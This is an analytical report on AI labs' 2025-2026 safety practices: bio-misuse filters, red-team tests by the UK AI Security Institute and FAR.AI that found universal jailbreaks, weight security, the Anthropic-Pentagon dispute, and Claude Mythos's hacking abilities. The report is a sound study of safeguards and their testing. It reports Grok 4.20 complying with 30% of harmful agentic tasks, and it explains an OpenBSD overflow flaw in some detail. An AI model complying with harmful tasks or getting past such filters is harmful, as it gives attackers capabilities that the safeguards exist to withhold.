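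Both labs concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's restrictions on many different questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all argued that making a weapon takes a long time and that an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly. A lab that misses one dangerous request can therefore still detect the attacker later and close the account. For the same reason, Anthropic did not try to block every isolated fact found in a textbook.

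The filters and account checks would not help if someone stole the model's weights, because the thief could run the model without them. Anthropic now requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are such large files, this limit slows a theft and gives Anthropic more time to notice it.

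Anthropic's security standard makes an important exception for theft by employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the model weights. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) points out that Anthropic added this exception just before it had to meet the standard, presumably because it could not meet the old one. That motive is a guess, but the timing deserves as much suspicion as a rival's late change to its own policy would.

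AI Lab Watch thought current models needed the third level on the RAND scale. It believed Google DeepMind's claim to have reached the second level but considered that inadequate. It found xAI's claim very implausible. OpenAI had not said which attackers it could stop.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI published the most about outside tests of its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had access to material that ordinary attackers would not see, including the private reasoning of OpenAI's monitors. Over four rounds of testing, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research group, spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial weaknesses, but concluded that it seemed more resistant than other models it had tested comparably. The public learned of these findings mainly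 through OpenAI's own system card.

OpenAI also tested whether the product would help people with no training in biology. Each participant took one quiz with ChatGPT agent and another with only search engines and other ordinary resources. The quizzes covered how to produce two dangerous biological agents. For one biological agent, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. For the other, it was 36.9% with ChatGPT agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI concluded that the product did not have a large effect. But it had designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, and the participants used a version with safeguards, so the results provide little evidence of what the unprotected model could do.

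Anthropic had outside auditors review the design of its security controls, and the auditors suggested important improvements. It also paid researchers to look for universal jailbreaks before the launch, and they found a small number that might have worked. AI Lab Watch thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters were fairly robust, though not a complete argument that their models were safe.

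Google DeepMind published almost nothing about how its safeguards worked or how well. xAI was also vague about its filters, but reported that Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of harmful requests, even when testers tried to get around its restrictions. AI Lab Watch doubted this because the model answered direct requests about making a nerve agent, but acknowledged that xAI might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose.

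Until May 2025, the labs defended their releases by arguing that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. AI Lab Watch objected at the time that the published evaluations did not support that conclusion. In OpenAI's April system card, for example, all the models tested beat the average human score on questions about virology experiments, and nearly all beat the 80th-percentile score of PhD experts on a test of practical knowledge. The models did worse than the experts' consensus answers. OpenAI rated o3 and o4-mini below High but did not specify what score would have changed that rating.

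The labs have conceded part of this criticism. Anthropic called such evaluations "inherently challenging" and said they take longer as a model nears the threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in June that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions". Because the labs treated their models as possibly dangerous, they no longer had to prove the models harmless, but their safety claims now depended on the safeguards.

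Other people doubted that the danger was real. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI responding to the objection that models only repeat what anyone can find through a search engine. The expert panels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide some evidence against that objection. Both compared the models with existing resources and found that the models could save an attacker time or effort. But OpenAI's experts also found that ChatGPT agent gave wrong details that could set back a user with some experience by months.

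Both labs said they withheld some details that could help attackers, so outsiders can't test some of the most important claims. The critic behind AI Lab Watch wrote in *ChatGPT Agent* that a claim by OpenAI to meet its own security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

### Later models, and models anyone can download

The safeguards were probably still in place in late 2026, though the evidence is better for some labs than for others. Anthropic kept level 3 as its own commitment when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, even though it had said it might withdraw these safeguards from Opus 4. In its *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI rated the model's reasoning version High and repeated, almost word for word, the explanation it had given for ChatGPT agent. In 2026 it published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, a plan to give trusted institutions advanced biological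 capabilities while it continues to develop safeguards. Google DeepMind was still studying how attackers might use its models when it wrote its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*.

xAI became somewhat more open about its filter. In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), it reported how often the filter missed requests for restricted knowledge in an internal test. In April 2026, in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it said that the filter still refused almost all direct requests of this kind. Its results on a broader test were less reassuring. Grok 4.20 went along with 30% of harmful tasks that required it to take actions, compared with 14% for Grok 4. That test is not specifically about biology, but it suggests that keeping one filter did not mean keeping every safeguard equally strong.

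Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, cannot adopt most of these measures. They cannot ban a user who runs the model on a private computer, and protecting weights from theft is pointless once they are published. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that a model with public weights might find it "difficult or impossible" to pass the required safety tests, because users could probably retrain it to remove its safeguards. These developers can still remove dangerous material from the training data and test a model before publishing it. But in August 2025, AI Lab Watch wrote that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing "basically nothing on safety".

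### The five checks

| Check | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | First to apply the full set | Forecast and first filter came before May | Threshold came before May; start of other work unclear | Last to describe its measures; start unclear |
| Wording | Set the pattern | Similar caution, but an older forecast | Closest echo, in stock phrases | No clear echo |
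| Cost | Security work and computing power | Outside scrutiny and blocked legitimate uses | Some unnecessary refusals | Little visible |
| Verification | Partial | Strongest for filters, weak for security | Weak | Very weak |
| Duration | Kept in the 2026 policy | Extended to GPT-5 | Risk studies continued with Gemini 3 Pro | Filter in use in April 2026 |

The safeguards restricted legitimate work and used the labs' resources, but these effects were hard to measure. In a deliberately difficult test, about 35% of the conversations that OpenAI's second filter flagged were harmless. OpenAI also withheld detailed laboratory advice from the general public, including people working on vaccines and medicines. It planned to restore some of these uses through *trusted access*, which gives a less restricted model only to vetted users. Anthropic said its filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing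 power, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks.

However, none of the four labs kept its model off the market. A careless lab could have matched xAI's narrow filters without losing many customers. It would have had more reason to avoid the outside testing that OpenAI allowed, because the testers might have found faults that it would have had to fix before launch.

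## The limits on military use claimed by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In February 2026 the US military already had Claude on its classified networks, but Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. The next day OpenAI announced its own military agreement and claimed the same two limits. This looks like the earlier cases, in which a rival repeated a safety claim soon after it drew attention, except that this time the customer punished Anthropic and signed with OpenAI.

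### What the Pentagon asked for

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototype AI tools for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The work ranged from logistics to "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The article draws on more than 400 pages of documents that the outlet sued the government to obtain.

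In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic dropped the implied pause from its safety policy the same day. This chronology comes from the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials warned they might force Anthropic to hand over the technology and bar it from future defence work if it refused.

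Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in a statement carried by DW that the military had no interest in either use Anthropic ruled out, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. So the two sides were mainly arguing about who would set the limits. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit, and Anthropic also wanted its own limits in the contract.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained on 26 February why the law was not enough. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was more limited. He thought current models were too unreliable to run them, but that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon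 offered compromise wording, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it came with "legalese" that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will.

The government carried out most of its threats. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. The Pentagon then gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

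One of the Pentagon's reasons was a conversation in which, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. This made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had said that the company never objected to particular military operations, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic itself gave the court press reports that it had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president.

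### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts reviewed the designations. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, provisionally in March and finally on 27 August. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported her finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's record "slim". But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. In *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, Popular AI (2026) considered this distinction the centre of the ruling.

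The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had sole authority over the other designation, which was made under a broader 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

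The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who could "manipulate" a product so that it stops performing a function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't use an old version for ever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for deliberate subversion, not for a supplier that openly enforces its restrictions, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

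On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court probably would, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### How OpenAI came to claim the same limits

OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" terms in early February, before the public clash, when it agreed to offer ChatGPT through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon programme. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would tolerate this. OpenAI supplied the ordinary public version with the standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse some requests.

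On 27 February, hours after the government cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks. Sam Altman wrote that two of OpenAI's most important safety principles were a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon agreed with both. The next day, OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had the same two red lines as Anthropic plus a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

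OpenAI's published contract language allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". The first version prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and tied even that limit to existing legal authorities. After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March that bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

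The amendment covered the purchase of Americans' data, which was the example Amodei had used. Within four days of his statement, OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic's position, at least in writing.

### The terms compared

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where it is legal | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
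| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous until AI is reliable enough | AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| High-stakes decisions | Not part of the dispute | AI may not make decisions for which the same rules require human approval |
| Source of the limit | The contract | The contract, mostly by reference to existing law and policy |
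| Enforcement | Anthropic, by holding the military to the contract | OpenAI, which can end the contract if the military breaks it |
| Technical controls | Training of each new version; no remote off switch | Cloud servers only, OpenAI's own filters, and cleared staff |

If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of autonomous weapons, Anthropic's ban on them would remain, because it depends on how reliable the model is. OpenAI's ban might not, because it seems to depend on the Pentagon's requirement. OpenAI disputes this, saying its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published language only partly supports that. A sentence about testing weapons cites a Pentagon directive by its 2023 date, but the sentence about human control has no date. The full contract may be clearer.

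OpenAI's best argument is that it can enforce its limits. It keeps its models on cloud servers, with filters it can update, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances working on the project. A drone that has to operate offline could not use such a model. OpenAI said other labs had reduced their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, and it considered its own terms better than those in Anthropic's original contract.

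A weaker promise may well protect people better than a stronger one if the lab can monitor only the weaker one. Anthropic seems to have known little about how the military used Claude. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude during the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Neither lab's limits would forbid using its models to help identify targets as long as people made the decisions.

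But keeping a model in the cloud does little to prevent surveillance, since cloud models are good at sorting through large databases. OpenAI depends on its filters, its staff and the wording of the contract to enforce its limit on surveillance, and critics have mostly attacked the wording. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". The published clauses don't define the word. A former Pentagon official thought the word "intentionally" would let the military break the rule and call it an accident. US agencies have also long maintained that they may lawfully collect Americans' data while spying on foreigners.

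Some of these critics have interests of their own. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright. Their worry about the wording still seems reasonable. OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, had told a member of the public that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale, but a declassified 2022 government report described the Pentagon and other agencies collecting such data. If OpenAI misunderstood what the law allowed, a ban based on the law was weaker than the company believed.

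OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its filters. Under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, that power could make OpenAI a supply-chain risk too, because OpenAI could use it to stop a model from performing a function. The Pentagon signed the contract anyway, probably because it minded technical controls less than a supplier's claim to overrule it. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, defended this view, arguing that a company embedded in military systems should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". Altman appears to have conceded the point. According to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept, he told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract.

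OpenAI therefore adopted Anthropic's limits, and may have added better monitoring, but gave up most of the power to decide what the limits meant.

### Other suppliers and the public

Albergotti reported that Google and xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" before OpenAI did, and had removed some of the restrictions built into their models. Google had dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025, a year after OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, but not with Anthropic, according to DW. One of the suppliers said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. That requirement is much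 vaguer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's limits.

Many consumers seem to have sided with Anthropic. In the days after its refusal, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Chart rankings reflect downloads over a short period, so they don't show how many people who downloaded Claude kept using it or gave up ChatGPT. On 6 March, protesters against OpenAI's contract displayed mock killer robots in front of the US Capitol.

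### What each company gave up

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Claiming a large loss helps the company's case in the dispute, but the loss was probably substantial. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised defence contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

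Anthropic also knew much of what it was risking. Amodei's statement of refusal listed the Pentagon's threats, including the supply-chain label. The company could have signed the compromise wording and kept describing its limits in public, as a careless lab probably would have. This makes the refusal a much better costly signal than withholding GPT-2 or Imagen, where the labs had no product to lose. Anthropic may have hoped that customers and employees would reward it, and some did, but it could hardly have counted on this to offset losing the government and its contractors as customers.

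OpenAI gained business by claiming the same limits. It gave up sales of models for drones and other devices that run without the cloud, and it angered some of the public. But the Pentagon said it did not want to do the things that OpenAI prohibited, so the ban required little of either side. OpenAI could still have been sincere. It told the government that Anthropic should not get the supply-chain label and asked it to offer other labs the same terms, both of which could have helped a competitor.

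The order of events suggests that OpenAI copied at least the public claim. Anthropic had excluded both uses from its military contracts from the start, while OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" weeks before it announced its red lines. The wording also matches more closely than in any of the earlier cases, and OpenAI itself drew the comparison. But both companies were negotiating with the same customer over the same clause, which would have led them to similar terms. OpenAI also says it had put off classified work until its safeguards were ready, so it may have been preparing some of them before Anthropic's refusal.

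Outsiders can verify Anthropic's refusal unusually well, because its opponent confirmed it in court. They can't verify how the military used Claude, and they know even less about OpenAI's agreement, from which OpenAI has published only extracts. The government released an amendment dated 27 February with a section called "System Oversight", but blacked out the entire section. The papers it released on Google and xAI contain no such section, though in September The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

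The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract version that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not final. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon removed it. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading as in the earlier version, but the government blacked out the text, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

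Anthropic has kept its limits even though it lost the business and, in September, was defeated in an appeal. OpenAI tightened its limits within days and said in September that they were still in its signed agreement. But there is no public record of the military asking OpenAI for something those limits forbid, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would refuse.

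## Claude Mythos and the restricted cybersecurity models of 2026

Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not offer the model to the public. In the model's system card, Anthropic said the reason was a "large increase in capabilities". Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic was mainly worried about its ability to attack computers.

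A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it, for example to take control of a machine. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Outsiders later found much stronger evidence for the claim about exploits than for the claim about vulnerabilities.

### What Anthropic reported

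*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a month of tests at Anthropic. It reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days, or previously unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and web browser. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 had made several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the test. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way to take over a remote machine, and had a working exploit the next morning.

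One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When a computer sends data over the internet, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked whether the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could report a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, making the stretch seem to begin both before a gap and after all the data received so far. OpenBSD would delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the entry it had just deleted, and crash.

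Anthropic ran its search of OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model specifically to do any of this. They thought the ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which suggests that other labs' models would gain it too as they improved. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected this to take six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

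Anthropic wanted defenders to use that time to fix the most important software. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, named after the programme, lists a price of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generates. The company also promised up to $100 million in free credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

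### OpenAI had started in February

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | | Starts Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 7 April | Announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | |
| 14 April | | Announces GPT-5.4-Cyber for its most thoroughly vetted users |
| Late April | | Releases GPT-5.5 to the public, with filters |
| 30 April | | Announces GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 7 May | | Begins a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |
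| 2 June | Adds about 150 organisations to Glasswing | |
| 9 June | Releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users | |
| 22 June | Mythos 5 is under US export controls | Updates GPT-5.5-Cyber |

Two months before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a way to give vetted people more freedom to use its models for security work. A request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from the program's owner or from an attacker, and filters that stopped the attacker also hindered the owner. OpenAI therefore let people verify their identity so that filters would block them less often. Security teams could ask for an invitation to use more capable or more permissive models. OpenAI also offered defenders $10 million in credits.

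This programme is strong evidence that OpenAI did not get the idea of vetted access from Mythos. But OpenAI required vetting only for riskier work, and everyone else could still use its latest model with filters, whereas Anthropic kept Mythos from the public entirely. Axios described Anthropic as the first AI company to withhold a new model in this way, which overlooks GPT-2 but is fair for models with these abilities.

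According to a corrected Axios story, OpenAI was planning in April to release a cybersecurity product to selected partners, separate from its next general model, known internally as Spud. Axios had earlier written, in an update to its report of 7 April, that OpenAI was finishing a model similar to Mythos and would release it only to a small set of companies. On 9 April Axios' *Scoop* reported that OpenAI would stagger the release of its new model, and Axios then corrected the headline and the story. The original version would have been good evidence that OpenAI was copying Anthropic's decision, but the corrected version describes an extension of the February programme.

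OpenAI released Spud to the public as GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. OpenAI had therefore seen Anthropic withhold a roughly similar model and chosen not to withhold its own.

On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Most of them would get existing models with fewer filters. Only the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. News reports that OpenAI was opening GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of people conflated these groups. OpenAI restricted its most permissive model in both April and May, so it did not reverse its policy as sharply as those reports suggest. It took a similar approach in biology in April with GPT-Rosalind, a research model for vetted customers.

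### The dispute over fear-based marketing

When Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing in April, the two companies were competing for the same government customers. That week, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cybersecurity staff in Washington and began briefing the US's closest intelligence allies. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the audience that OpenAI's approach would help smaller organisations such as local water utilities. Anthropic's dealings with the government were harder because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, though the National Security Agency was testing Mythos.

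OpenAI made a more serious version of Altman's argument in writing, saying it did not think it was appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and wanted clear criteria and automated identity checks to determine access. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber on 30 April, it contrasted its approach with restricting such tools to "a very small group of approved partners".

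This objection to Project Glasswing is reasonable because the first partners were mostly large technology companies, which already had some of the best security teams in the world. A hospital or water company had to rely on those companies to fix the software it used. Anthropic partly conceded the point in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), where it added organisations in power, water and healthcare and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools.

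But the objection also applies to OpenAI's own top tier. A water company also needed OpenAI's approval before it could buy GPT-5.5-Cyber, and during the preview OpenAI approved only defenders of critical infrastructure. The labs agreed that some abilities should go only to vetted users, but disagreed about how many users should get them and whether the public should have the underlying model.

### What each lab kept back

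OpenAI illustrated its three levels of access with a known flaw in a popular web-programming tool. When a user asked for an exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered a safer alternative, such as a program that checks whether a website has the flaw. For a vetted user, GPT-5.5 wrote a working exploit with a vulnerable test server to try it on. GPT-5.5-Cyber would also run the exploit against a live target, as companies pay professional testers to do to their own systems. Even vetted users could not get help with stealing passwords or spreading malware.

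OpenAI also said it did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Nearly all the ability was therefore already in the public model, behind filters. If an attacker found a reliable way round those filters, the vetting would achieve little. Anthropic did not need filters to stop misuse by millions of strangers, but it did have to trust about 50 organisations not to misuse the model or let anyone steal their access.

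| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| What the public could use in late April | Older Claude models | GPT-5.5, with filters |
| Users in April | About 50 organisations | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams; fewer in the top tier |
| Vetting | Anthropic selected partners, and later ones had to meet its security requirements | Identity checks for individuals; more proof of defensive work for the top tier |
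| Extra conditions | Partners share what they learn | Stronger login security; possible limits on customers who let OpenAI keep no records |
| Free credits | Up to $100 million | $10 million |
| Expansion by late June | About 200 organisations in more than 15 countries | Partners in Europe, Asia, Canada and Australia |

Anthropic published a much more detailed case for its restriction than OpenAI did. Anthropic's technical post gave success rates, costs and descriptions of particular flaws, and its system card reported more tests. OpenAI mainly published principles and examples. It may have needed less evidence, since it was asking the public to accept a smaller restriction.

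Even so, the labs may have restricted their models for the same reason. OpenAI had started training its models specifically for cyber safety with GPT-5.2, and it rated GPT-5.4 High for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. Both labs could also borrow from the security profession, where researchers usually keep a new flaw secret until the software's maker has had time to fix it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Axios that limiting a model's release was "the same debate we've had for decades". The labs recruit from that profession, so they would have known its customs without looking at each other. DiMaggio and Powell called this kind of professional influence a normative process.

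### Fable 5 made the two programmes more alike

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which has those abilities, to everyone, and its launch announcement called the new safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

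Anthropic is unlikely to have developed the safeguards in the intervening week, and it wrote in June that it had been improving them for months. The two statements can be partly reconciled. On 2 June Anthropic had said it was difficult to make safeguards strong enough to stop attackers but precise enough not to stop defenders. With Fable 5, it largely gave up on precision. When a user asks about cybersecurity or certain areas of biology, Anthropic passes the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic said it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious. Still, the 2 June statement gave no indication that a public version was a week away.

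Vetted users got Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic now had roughly the same arrangement as OpenAI, with a filtered model for the public and a more permissive version for approved users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a more standardised trusted-access programme and that OpenAI already had a similar one. If either lab copied the other, it was more likely Anthropic. But Anthropic did not need OpenAI's example, because it had already exempted vetted users from its biology filters in 2025. When it announced Mythos Preview, it had also said that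 it hoped to release such models widely once it had better safeguards.

### Was the danger real?

Several critics, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, doubted Anthropic's account of the model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates, which measure how often the model reports a flaw that does not exist. Gary Marcus saw a repeat of a pattern he traces to GPT-2, in which a lab raises alarm about a model and then releases it.

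Khlaaf's objection matters because a tool that reports a thousand flaws is not impressive if 990 of them don't exist. Anthropic had some relevant evidence. Many of its results concern errors in how a program uses memory, which standard software can confirm automatically by monitoring the program as it runs. Carlini and colleagues found no false positives of this kind in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. They also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%.

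These results don't fully answer Khlaaf. The reviewers were checking reports that had already passed an automatic screening, and agreement about severity doesn't measure the false-positive rate. Anthropic extrapolated from these reviews to thousands of serious flaws, most of which no person had yet checked.

Mythos Preview did less well on curl, a very widely used program for transferring data. It reported one real vulnerability, of low severity, and four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws to a "higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. But curl was an unusually hard test because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reviewed the public evidence, also notes that the curl maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare thought there were few false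 positives overall.

The security start-up AISLE argued that much older or smaller models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had described. But recognising a known flaw may be much easier than finding a new one, and AISLE sells a competing service. Still, its chief executive, Stanislav Fort, drew a useful distinction when he told Axios that restricting a model made more sense if the worry was its ability to write exploits rather than to find flaws.

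Anthropic later said that exploits were one of its main reasons for restricting Claude Mythos. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks.

The best outside evidence supports that concern. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any puzzles at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

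The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, Axios reported. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public and no catastrophe had followed, so some sceptics concluded that Mythos was nothing special. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had filters, so its safe release is weak evidence of what would have happened without them. GPT-5.5 also seems to have been less capable than the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used an unfinished version, and that several tests were too easy to separate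 the two models.

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (plausible range: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a major advance in writing exploits, but was less sure that it was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws.

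The danger was therefore real, though Anthropic's most striking claims, about thousands of undiscovered flaws, were not its best supported. The gap between the models is also a reasonable justification for OpenAI restricting GPT-5.5 less than Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

### Did the restriction help defenders?

By the start of June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded by 21 prominent organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some flaws found in those months had probably not yet been recorded publicly.

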